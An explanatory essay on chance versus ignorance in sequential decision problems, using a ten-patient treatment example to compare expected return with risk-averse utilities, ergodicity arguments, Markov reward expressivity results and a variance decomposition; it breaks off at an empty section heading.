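# Chance and ignorance in high-stakes sequential decisions, and when expected return is the wrong objective

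## Sequential decisions and the two sources of uncertainty

In a sequential decision problem, someone acts, sees what follows and acts again, and earlier actions change what can happen later. A farmer who sprays a field through a season faces such a problem, as does a hospital that decides patient by patient whether to keep using a new treatment. The usual approach in economics, engineering and computer science is to look for the plan with the best average result. That is harder to defend when one error can ruin the farm or kill a patient. An average also doesn't distinguish between two sources of uncertainty about a plan's result, which are chance in the events themselves and the decision-maker's ignorance of how the world works. More data can reduce only the ignorance.

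### States, actions and returns

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) build it from a set of states, including a starting state, a set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every combination of state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there.

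*Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), a lecture on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns how to act by trial and error), illustrates the parts of a sequential decision problem with pest control on a farm. The state includes the weather and the size of the pest population. The actions are which pesticide to spray and how much. The transition probabilities describe how the population grows or shrinks, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. One run of the process lasts a year.

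A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The simplest policies look only at the current state and always pick the same action there; others remember what has happened so far, or choose among actions at random. Following a policy once from start to finish produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their sum is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and γ = 1 counts them in full. Because the transitions are random, the same policy can give a different return on every run. Its expected return is the average return over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

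To find that policy in a problem with a fixed number of steps, one starts at the end. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can still collect from state s at step t. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so the value there is 0. For every earlier step, the Bellman equation gives

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The action that attains the maximum is the one to take in state s at step t. Solving backwards works because the average over the whole future equals the average, across next states, of the average future from each of them. Mathematicians call this the tower property. As Petrik's derivation shows, it also matters that a fixed reward or a discount factor passes straight through an average, so that one number per state is all that the present choice needs from the future.

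With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) policies that pick an action based on the state and step. The backward calculation avoids evaluating them one by one and takes about 2,000 multiplications.

### Chance and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, is uncertainty about outcomes that would remain even if the decision-maker had the true model. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is uncertainty about which model is true, and more data could reduce it. In Petrik's farm example, the rain and temperature are uncertain because of chance, while the pests' response to a pesticide is uncertain because of ignorance. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an autonomous car does not reach exactly the same speed each time the accelerator is pressed with the same force, because of chance in the form of small effects that nobody can track. If the car's mass could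 be anything from 950 to 1,050 kg, that uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more accurate scales would reduce it.

In an MDP, the decision-maker is often ignorant of the transition probabilities themselves. Badings and colleagues describe this as a mixed type of uncertainty, in which the transitions are random and the decision-maker knows only that their probabilities lie somewhere in a set. Structural engineers face the same mixture. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) treats chance as a property of the structure and ignorance as a property of the person analysing it. In its example, a structure fails when the load exceeds its resistance. If the resistance has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the load has mean 20 and standard deviation 4, the probability of failure is about 0.0027. But engineers have to estimate those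 four numbers from limited data, so the failure probability is itself uncertain.

*Aleatoric* comes from the Latin *alea*, a die or a game of dice, and *epistemic* from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The distinction is nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find both kinds of uncertainty in Pascal's work. He and Fermat worked out how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, where the result can differ each time one plays. His wager on the existence of God, which came soon afterwards, concerns a question that has a definite answer the gambler doesn't know. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace how the terms were used later. They were first used to distinguish two interpretations of probability, as a stable frequency and as a degree of belief. Risk modellers then used them to classify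 the uncertainty in a model, with a 1996 paper by Hora as an early example, and machine learning researchers adopted them from risk modelling.

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) gives a practical version of the definition, in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The label therefore depends partly on the modeller. Whether the division is sound is also disputed, since even a die roll is predictable in principle to someone who could measure the throw.

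### A treatment for ten patients

Suppose a hospital can give a new treatment to up to ten patients, one after another. Each use brings a benefit of 1. With probability p it also causes a serious harm, which has a value of −8, so a use is worth 1 without the harm and −7 with it. Not treating a patient is worth 0. There is no discounting.

The problem has two versions. In the KNOWN version, the hospital knows that p = 0.1. In the UNKNOWN version, p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, and its value is the same for every patient. This could be because nobody yet knows whether the treatment has a dangerous side effect. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives a parameter with a fixed but unknown value as a standard case of epistemic uncertainty, and p in the UNKNOWN version is such a parameter.

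The KNOWN version is a small MDP that the Bellman equation can solve. The state is the number of patients left, and the reward for treating is its average value, 1 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.2. With one patient left, treating is worth 0.2 and not treating is worth 0, so the hospital treats. With two left, treating adds another 0.2, for a total of 0.4. Working back to the first patient gives a value of 2 and the policy "treat everyone".

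The UNKNOWN version is a pair of candidate MDPs, one harmless (p = 0) and one dangerous (p = 0.2), each with probability ½. For a single use, the chance of harm is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, as before. The expected return is 1 if p = 0 and −0.6 if p = 0.2, which averages to 0.2, also as before. In both versions, the hospital gets 1 with probability 0.9 and −7 with probability 0.1, so any criterion that depends only on the outcome probabilities for one patient must rank the two versions equally, however risk-averse it is.

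Ten uses also have the same expected return in both versions, namely 2. (This assumes that the hospital treats all ten patients whatever happens, and so gives up the option of stopping after a harm.) The probabilities behind that average are another matter:

| Harms in ten uses | Total return | KNOWN | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.349 | 0.554 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.387 | 0.134 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.194 | 0.151 |
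| 3 | −14 | 0.057 | 0.101 |
| 4 or more | −22 or worse | 0.013 | 0.060 |

The top row gives the probability that all ten patients escape harm. When p is known to be 0.1, this is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. When p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, it is the average of 1 and 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, which is 0.554. Ignorance therefore makes the best result more likely, but it increases the probability of the worst results by a larger factor. Four or more harms are nearly five times as probable in the UNKNOWN version. The chance of a result in between falls, especially the chance of exactly one harm.

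### Why the difference appears only when decisions repeat

Suppose there are two patients. In the KNOWN version, the second patient's chance of harm is 0.1 whatever happened to the first. In the UNKNOWN version, harm to the first patient rules out p = 0 and raises the second patient's chance of harm to 0.2. If the first patient is unharmed, the second patient's chance falls slightly, to about 0.089. The outcomes are correlated because both depend on the same unknown p, not because one patient physically affects the other. The chance that both suffer harm is therefore 0.02 in the UNKNOWN version, compared with 0.01 in the KNOWN version.

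The variance of the number of harms (the average squared distance from its mean) puts a size on this. One patient contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in either version. If patients are independent, n of them contribute n × 0.09. In the UNKNOWN version every pair of patients adds something as well, because p lies 0.1 above or below its average for both of them at once:

- KNOWN: variance = 0.09n
- UNKNOWN: variance = 0.09n + 0.01n(n − 1)

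The extra term is zero when n = 1, so the versions look identical for one patient. When n = 10, it equals 0.9 and doubles the variance. It grows roughly with the square of n, so it dominates the variance in long sequences.

Risk analysts and machine learning researchers have both encountered this effect. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who has misjudged the character of the uncertainty may miss this dependence. Pedroni and Zio (2013) study fault trees, which are diagrams of how the failures of parts combine to make a whole system fail. *Uncertainty Analysis in Fault Tree Models with Dependent Basic Events* distinguishes "objective" dependence between the events from "state-of-knowledge" dependence between the estimates of their probabilities. If a contaminated batch injured several patients at once, that would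 be objective dependence. The UNKNOWN version has only state-of-knowledge dependence, at full strength, because all ten patients share one p.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) give a more extreme case in *From Predictions to Decisions*. One forecaster thinks a coin lands heads two times in three, independently on each toss. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that it is heads. Both put the chance of tails on the next toss at one third, but the first puts the chance of ten tails in a row at one in 59,049, while the second puts it at one in three. Checking only their forecasts for a single toss could never show which forecaster to trust.

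In the treatment example, with the policy fixed in advance, how closely the parts of the return move together doesn't affect the expected return. The return is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when its parts are correlated. Correlation can matter when the reward is not a sum. Wen and colleagues describe a service that recommends two films and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. Viewers are of two equally likely types. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing an unknown viewer. Two others each have only a 50% chance, but one is almost certain to please the first type and the other is almost certain to please the second. Choosing the best films one by one picks the 62% pair, which leaves a chance of more than 10% that the viewer likes neither, while the 50% pair succeeds almost every time.

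### When the stakes are high

*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines high-stakes decisions as those that could cause large financial or emotional losses and are costly to reverse. A decision that could seriously injure a patient has both properties. It also matters whether good and bad results have the chance to average out. *Low stakes alignment*, an essay on how to give AI systems the right objectives, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. By that standard, the stakes depend partly on how fast the decision-maker can correct course. A hospital that sees each result before treating the next patient is in a safer position than one that treats all ten on the same morning.

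A decision is high-stakes if its losses are severe, irreversible, or not averaged out over many repetitions. Any one of these conditions is enough reason to question expected return as an objective, but does not show that it is wrong.

Repetition does not always lower the stakes, because small risks add up. Kunreuther and colleagues give the example of a plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an earthquake in any given year, or about 1 in 5 over a working life of 25 years. If the first earthquake destroys the plant, later years cannot make up for the loss. They also point out that people facing such decisions have little data to learn from and rarely get clear feedback, so ignorance tends to be greatest in the severe cases.

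Ignorance does not average out the way chance does. If the hospital treats 1,000 patients instead of ten, again regardless of results, the expected return is 200 in both versions. In the KNOWN version, the total will fall within about 150 of that 95% of the time, and a loss is very unlikely. In the UNKNOWN version, the total is 1,000 if the treatment is harmless and around −600 if it is harmful, so it is almost never near 200.

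## Deciding whether expected return is an adequate objective

A hospital that judges its policies by expected return is indifferent between versions of the treatment problem, even with 1,000 patients, when only the UNKNOWN version carries a serious risk of a large loss. Most people would care about that difference. Defenders of averaging have a good answer, which is to average something other than the return, but this creates other problems when decisions are made in sequence.

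### Averages that nobody experiences

Suppose one policy reliably earns 5, and another earns 11 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses this pair to illustrate risk aversion. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5. Someone who takes it a thousand times, with independent results, can count on earning close to 5.5 per run, so choosing by the average makes obvious sense. That reason doesn't apply to someone who takes the gamble only once, because they will get either 0 or 11.

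Repetition doesn't help if a bad result ends the run. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot on one trip in 100, on average. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But if the robot always takes the direct route, someone will almost surely wreck it eventually, and it will earn nothing after that.

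This example is an objection to using the average per trip more than to using expected return. If the return covers the robot's whole working life, destruction already lowers it, because all later deliveries are lost. Over N trips, the direct route has an expected total of 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ) and the safe route has 80N, which is higher when N is 23 or more. So when a policy with a high expected return risks ruin, it helps to check first whether the return leaves out the losses that ruin would cause. A short horizon or a low discount factor can leave out most of them.

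*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes a coin game in which a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails each round. Average wealth grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5% per round. If everyone starts with 100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about 13,150 because a few players become extremely rich, while the median player has about 0.5 left and only 14% of players are ahead.

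Baumann and colleagues report that a popular learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also fails at this game when it can choose what fraction of its wealth to stake. The policies it learned were less ruinous than staking everything, but they still lost wealth over time. Staking a quarter each round would have made typical wealth grow by about 0.6% per round.

Physicists call a process ergodic if the average over time within one long run equals the average across many runs. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic. The UNKNOWN version of the treatment problem is not ergodic either, but the cause there is ignorance. In a long run, the average return per patient settles at 1 or at −0.6, never at the expected 0.2. Baumann and colleagues list several ways ergodicity can fail, including when a process has disconnected parts, so that a run starting in one part can never reach another. The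 UNKNOWN version has disconnected parts if p is counted as part of the state.

Ole Peters has built a research programme on this point. With Gell-Mann, he proposes that a rational person should maximise the growth of wealth over time. If gains and losses are proportional to wealth, that means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth; if they are fixed amounts, it means maximising the expected change in wealth. Peters and Gell-Mann accept that the ordinary mean is a reasonable guide when the stakes are tiny compared with wealth, and they say their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles. The ergodicity argument is therefore about repeated decisions, and someone facing a single choice between 5 and the gamble on 11 needs a different argument.

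### Expected utility instead of expected return

Defenders of averaging usually argue that people should maximise average utility, a number for how much each outcome is worth to them, and need not maximise average money or points. The idea comes partly from a puzzle that Nicolas Bernoulli posed in 1713, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) recounts. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays out $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payout (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, …), so the expected payout is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. If each extra dollar matters less the more money a person has, the game can have a finite expected utility.

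John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the defence its modern form in 1944. They began with a person's preferences between gambles and imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
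- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance p of A (and otherwise C) is at least as good as the same chance of B (and otherwise C), and vice versa.

They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. The theorem doesn't assume that choices are repeated, so it also covers one-off choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the older argument that maximising expected utility pays off in the long run has somewhat fallen out of favour, and much of the case for maximising it now rests on axioms such as these.

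Preferring 5 for sure to the gamble on 11 is thus coherent. If utility is the square root of the return, the sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 3.32 = 1.66. The theorem supports maximizing expected utility, which is equivalent to maximizing expected return only for someone whose utility rises linearly with the return.

Utility also distinguishes the two versions of the treatment problem. Suppose the hospital gives double weight to a total below zero, so that a total of −6 has a utility of −12. The plan to treat all ten patients regardless of results then has an expected utility of −0.26 in the KNOWN version and −1.81 in the UNKNOWN version, although its expected return is 2 in both. The hospital would rather treat nobody than follow this plan, though the preference is slight in the KNOWN version.

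The defence is so flexible that it gives little guidance. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that the axioms only require someone to maximise the expectation of some increasing function of, for example, the number of lives saved. That function can curve as sharply as one likes, so the axioms allow any degree of risk aversion about lives. They leave open the ethical question of how much worse three harms are than one.

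The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the continuity axiom fails if an outcome is infinitely bad. A hospital that regarded a patient's death as infinitely bad could not accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of it for any benefit, so it could hardly treat anyone.

### Growth rates against utilities

Peters's programme rejects this defence. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) objects that an average over possible outcomes needs some link to what the decision-maker will experience. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) argues, more provocatively, that such an average assumes infinitely many parallel universes.

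Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) argue in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility is a way to choose between gambles and doesn't require anyone to receive the expected value. They also give an example in which average growth rate is a poor guide to choice. Process A divides a fortune of $10,000 by 1,000 in each of three rounds, leaving less than a cent. In each round, process B multiplies the fortune by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10 to the power −200,000. B has a more than 99.9% chance of producing $10 million, but its average growth rate is far lower than A's because the logarithm of a number that close to zero is hugely negative. Almost everyone would choose B. Expected logarithmic utility also ranks A above B, so the example is an objection to using that as well.

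*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares maximising long-run growth with maximising expected utility for an investor who divides wealth between a safe asset with return r and a stock with expected return μ and volatility σ. Maximising long-run growth means putting a share (μ − r)/σ² of wealth into the stock. Maximising expected utility, for a standard family of utility functions, gives a share of (μ − r)/(kσ²), where k measures risk aversion. The two agree only when k = 1, the case of logarithmic utility.

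So the growth rule reflects one particular attitude to risk. An investor with k = 2 holds half as much stock as the growth rule prescribes and gets three quarters of the extra growth, with half the volatility. That is reasonable for someone who will need the money in ten years. *Menger 1934 revisited* reports a similar objection by the economist Paul Samuelson, that the argument from time averages assumes an infinite horizon. This investor's wealth also still grows in the long run, so *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* goes too far when it claims that people who maximise any other expected utility are sure to lose utility over time.

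Toda's main charge is that the programme makes too few testable predictions to count as science. For choosing an objective, the more relevant observation is that growth maximisers have offered no solution for an investor who also earns and spends along the way. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer don't accept all of Peters's critique, but they think non-ergodicity matters for how economies work.

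The economists have the stronger argument about foundations, but a designer can still follow Peters in checking whether gains and losses compound and whether a single run can get stuck with a bad average.

### Turning a utility into a reward

A reinforcement learning program maximises the expected sum of the rewards it receives at each step. To make it cautious, a designer would have to write the utility into those rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" implies that this is always possible, because it holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward.

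Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They take a goal to be a set of preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and one can always pay out the change in that utility as the reward for each step. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, a fifth axiom is necessary. With all five, the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

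u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where the discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, may differ from step to step. The five axioms are both necessary and sufficient.

Bowling and colleagues call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. In its simplest form, with γ = 1, it requires that if an extra step has to go in front of one of two equally likely histories, the person does not care which. The hospital that gives double weight to losses does care. In one history, nine patients escape harm, for a total of 9. In the other, two of the nine suffer harm, for a total of −7. The extra step is a tenth patient who suffers harm, which is worth −7. Putting it in front of the good history gives an expected utility of ½ × 2 + ½ × (−14) = −6. Putting it in front of the bad one gives ½ × 9 + ½ × (−28) = −9.5.

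Among ten treated patients, the first harm lowers this hospital's utility by 8, the second by 14, and each later one by 16. A reward that depends only on the current patient must subtract the same amount for each harm, so it can't match these differing losses.

Skalse and Abate proved a general result of this kind. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns from two Markov rewards with the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and let γ be at least 0.5. Suppose that for every pair of trajectories (infinite sequences of states and actions) x and y,

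G₁(x) ≤ G₁(y) if and only if G₂(x) ≤ G₂(y).

Then G₁ = b·G₂ + a for constants a and b, with b > 0, so a second reward that puts all trajectories in the same order can only rescale the return and add a constant. Therefore, no Markov reward has a return equal to −exp(−αG), ln G, a power of G such as its square root, or G − αG², where G is the original return. These are the standard utility functions for modelling risk aversion.

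Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but it does need some lower limit. With γ = 0.1, for example, giving three actions rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 orders all trajectories the same way as giving them 0, 0.4 and 1, because the first difference in reward always outweighs everything later. Yet neither return is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. The condition hardly matters in practice, since designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

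### Constraints and other goals that no reward captures

Many designers would rather set a limit on harm than decide how much reward would offset it. Skalse and Abate consider a rule that requires policies to reach a minimum expected return on one reward, then ranks those that do by a second reward. They prove that no single Markov reward produces the same ranking unless the minimum makes no difference or the two rewards already rank all policies alike. More generally, the only way to merge several rewards into one without changing the ranking is to add them with fixed weights.

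Bowling and colleagues show that an objective with a limit can violate two of the axioms, independence and continuity. In the treatment problem, suppose the hospital knows that p = 0.1 and wants as many benefits as possible, subject to a limit of 0.5 expected harms. It prefers treating five patients to treating ten, because treating ten would exceed the limit. Now suppose it will first toss a coin and cancel the whole programme on tails. Treating ten on heads then brings 0.5 expected harms and 5 expected benefits, while treating five brings 0.25 and 2.5. Both plans meet the limit, so the hospital now prefers treating ten, a reversal that independence forbids.

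That could count against either the axiom or the constraint. A patient who arrives after the coin has landed on heads faces the same danger as before, which suggests that a limit on the expected number of harms can be met without making anyone safer.

Some instructions require that certain options stay open, such as Skalse and Abate's example, "You should always be able to return to the start state". This instruction matters wherever mistakes can be irreversible. In any one known environment, a designer could list the states from which the start can't be reached and penalise them. But no single reward expresses the instruction in every environment, and learning programs often work in environments that their designers don't fully know.

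Markov rewards cannot express even some simple tasks. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states, regardless of which action it takes in which state. No Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. The example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which also gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a Markov reward can express a given task and for constructing the reward if so.

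### What a cleverer reward can still do

These results are less damaging than they may sound because, as Skalse and Abate themselves note, any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some Markov reward. The reward can be 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other. This construction is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know the right policy. It also guarantees only that the policy ranks first. Learning programs in complex environments usually end up with suboptimal policies, so how the reward ranks those matters too.

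A nonlinear utility can also work if no two paths lead to the same state, as in a branching tree, because the current state then reveals the whole history. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not work as intended in a different one.

The most useful remedy is to add the reward so far to the state. When the running total goes from g to g′, the designer sets the new reward to the change in utility, u(g′) − u(g). Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the final total, apart from a constant. A hospital that keeps a running total can therefore penalize one harm by 8 and another by 16, depending on the total so far. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares rewards on the same states, but planning with the larger state takes more computation.

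Bowling and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a program that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the objective is the mean minus a penalty times the variance, the second policy is better for any penalty above 2, but the program can follow it only if the state includes the first reward. A variance penalty also conflicts with the independence axiom in general, because the variance of a mixture of gambles is not the average of their variances. Adding the first reward to the state can therefore make the best policy available, but it does not make expected reward agree with the penalized objective on every gamble.

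This helps with a dispute over a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They claimed that a single reward signal can represent risk-averse utilities and weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) answered in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum excludes some worthwhile compromises between objectives, and that a single reward is a special case of several rewards. Silver and colleagues are right about risk-averse utilities only if the state can include the running total of reward. Vamplew and colleagues are right about limits and other non-linear trade-offs between expected returns, whether or not the state can include that total.

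### Whether a rational agent may go beyond expected utility

So far, dislike of risk has been part of the utility. Some philosophers think it can also be a separate attitude, and they reject the independence axiom because it excludes this attitude.

The axiom looks harmless in ordinary cases. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) describes a driver who prefers route X to route Y for the last part of a journey. The driver must first cross a bridge that may be closed, and if it is, must take a long detour instead. Since the detour is the same under either plan, the chance of a closed bridge is no reason to switch from X to Y.

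The economist Maurice Allais challenged the axiom in 1953 with two choices, usually told in these amounts:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take the certain million in choice 1 and the chance of $5 million in choice 2. No utility function allows both. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller. The choices differ only in an 89% chance of $1 million, which is part of both options in choice 1 and neither option in choice 2.

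Allais's cases count against expected utility as a description of behaviour, and Doctor and colleagues point out that economists have long accepted this. *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (Buchak, 2016) argues that such preferences need not be irrational. One person may prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100 because the bus home costs exactly $50. Another may have the same preference because they dislike gambling, even though they value every dollar equally. Expected utility has to explain both preferences by the shape of the utility function, although only the first person's reason concerns what money is worth to them.

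Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r that turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight. With outcomes ordered from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, the value of a gamble is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies this to an even chance of losing 100 or winning 200. The expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50, while the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) emphasises, two people with the same probabilities and the same utilities can then disagree about a gamble.

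The theory can accommodate Allais's choices. Let r(p) = p², and let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. In choice 1, the certain million has a value of 1 and the gamble has a value of 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In choice 2, the chance at $1 million has a value of 0.0121 and the chance at $5 million has a value of 0.02. The person therefore takes the certain million in choice 1 and the chance at $5 million in choice 2, as many people do.

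This approach is most vulnerable in sequential decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that anyone who does not maximise expected utility will over time be either inconsistent or influenced by something other than consequences. To see the inconsistency with the same numbers, suppose there is an 89% chance of receiving $1 million outright, and an 11% chance of getting to choose between $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. At the start, the probabilities are the same as in choice 1, so the person plans to take the sure million. But if they do get to choose, the gamble is then worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the sure million only 1, so they take the gamble instead.

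Someone who maximises expected utility never makes a plan and then prefers to abandon it partway through, because outcomes that can no longer happen don't affect their choices. Solving a problem backwards with the Bellman equation relies on the same property. Supporters of rival theories reply either that their theories avoid this inconsistency or that there is nothing wrong with it. One could avoid it by resolving to stick to the plan, for instance, but then outcomes that can no longer happen influence the decision.

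Defenders of expected utility can answer the Allais paradox by distinguishing between outcomes that pay the same amount. Ending up with nothing may feel worse after turning down a certain million than after losing on a long shot. If these count as different outcomes with different utilities, the conflict with independence disappears. But a sufficiently fine description of the outcomes can make almost any preference consistent with the axioms, which then hardly constrain anyone.

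Neither side has a decisive argument, but abandoning expected utility has a clear practical drawback: the designer must then decide whether the policy may depart from its original plan along the way. It also matters whose attitude to risk is at issue. Buchak applies her theory to risky early trials of HIV cures, where volunteers accept the danger for themselves. This does not justify a hospital imposing its own attitude to risk on patients.

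### When the mean is enough

Expected return is an adequate objective if any reasonable attitude to risk would lead to the same choice. This is usually true when there are many small-stakes decisions, their results are independent, and later gains can make up for earlier losses.

Whether a stake is small depends on the decision-maker's reserves. In the coin game, a player who stakes everything has average growth of 5% per round and typical growth of about −5%. For a player who stakes 1% of their wealth, they are 0.050% and 0.049%, so the choice between them no longer matters.

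To see whether repetition really evens out the results, one can calculate how heavily losses would have to count before the decision changes. For a plan whose alternative is worth 0, the break-even weight is the expected gain divided by the expected loss:

E[max(G, 0)] / E[max(−G, 0)]

where G is the total return. If a unit of loss counts for more than this many units of gain, doing nothing is better. These are the weights for treating a fixed number of patients regardless of results:

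| Patients | KNOWN | UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | over 1,000 | 1.67 |

With 1,000 patients and a known risk, only someone with an extreme dislike of losses would refuse, so the mean is enough. In the UNKNOWN version, all the patients share the same unknown p, so the programme is in effect one large bet, and the weight never rises above 1.67 however many patients there are.

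The calculation depends on the return used in it, so if a bad result could end the programme, G must cover a long enough period to include everything that would be lost, as with the robot in the crowd. If the break-even weight is close to 1, expected return alone can't settle the decision, and someone has to decide how much more a loss should count than a gain of the same size, or how much harm is too much.

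## Separating chance from ignorance in a return

To find out how much of a plan's risk comes from ignorance, a designer can split the variance of the return into a part due to chance and a part due to ignorance. The split takes a few lines of algebra, but estimating the two parts is harder, especially when a program has to learn its model from data.

### Splitting the variance

Let G be the return of a fixed policy and M the true model, which is unknown and has the probabilities that the posterior gives it. Let m(M) be the expected return if M is the true model. Then

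G − E[G] = (G − m(M)) + (m(M) − E[G])

The first bracket is luck within a model, and the second is the distance between that model's average and the average over all models. Squaring and averaging gives the two squared brackets plus a cross term. The cross term is zero, because within any one model the second bracket is constant and the first averages to zero. This leaves the law of total variance:

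Var(G) = E[Var(G | M)] + Var(E[G | M])

The first term is the variance that would remain, on average, if the true model were known, so researchers interpret it as aleatoric. The second term measures how much the candidate models disagree about the expected return. Researchers interpret it as epistemic because it goes to zero as data concentrate the posterior on one model.

Suppose the hospital treats ten patients regardless of results. For a given p, the number of harms has mean 10p and variance 10p(1 − p). In the KNOWN version, the variance is 0.9, all from chance. In the UNKNOWN version, the mean and variance are both 0 if p = 0, and they are 2 and 1.6 if p = 0.2. The average of the two variances, 0.8, is the part due to chance, and the variance of the two means, 1.0, is the part due to ignorance. Each harm lowers the return by 8, so the variances of the return are 64 times as large. Chance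 contributes 57.6 in the KNOWN version and 51.2 in the UNKNOWN version, while ignorance contributes 0 and 64.

In the UNKNOWN version with n patients, chance contributes 0.08n harms² of variance and ignorance contributes 0.01n². Ignorance accounts for 11% of the variance with one patient, 56% with ten and over 99% with 1,000.

The split also depends on the policy. If the hospital stops after the first harm, the variance of the return in the UNKNOWN version falls to 12.6 from chance plus 40.2 from ignorance. Stopping removes three quarters of the first part but only about 37% of the second.

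Learning can change the first term, the aleatoric part, because it is an average over models, so the term is only loosely "irreducible", as people often call it. Once a harm has shown that p = 0.2, the split for ten further patients is 1.6 + 0, with the ignorance removed and the estimate of chance doubled.

### Splitting the entropy

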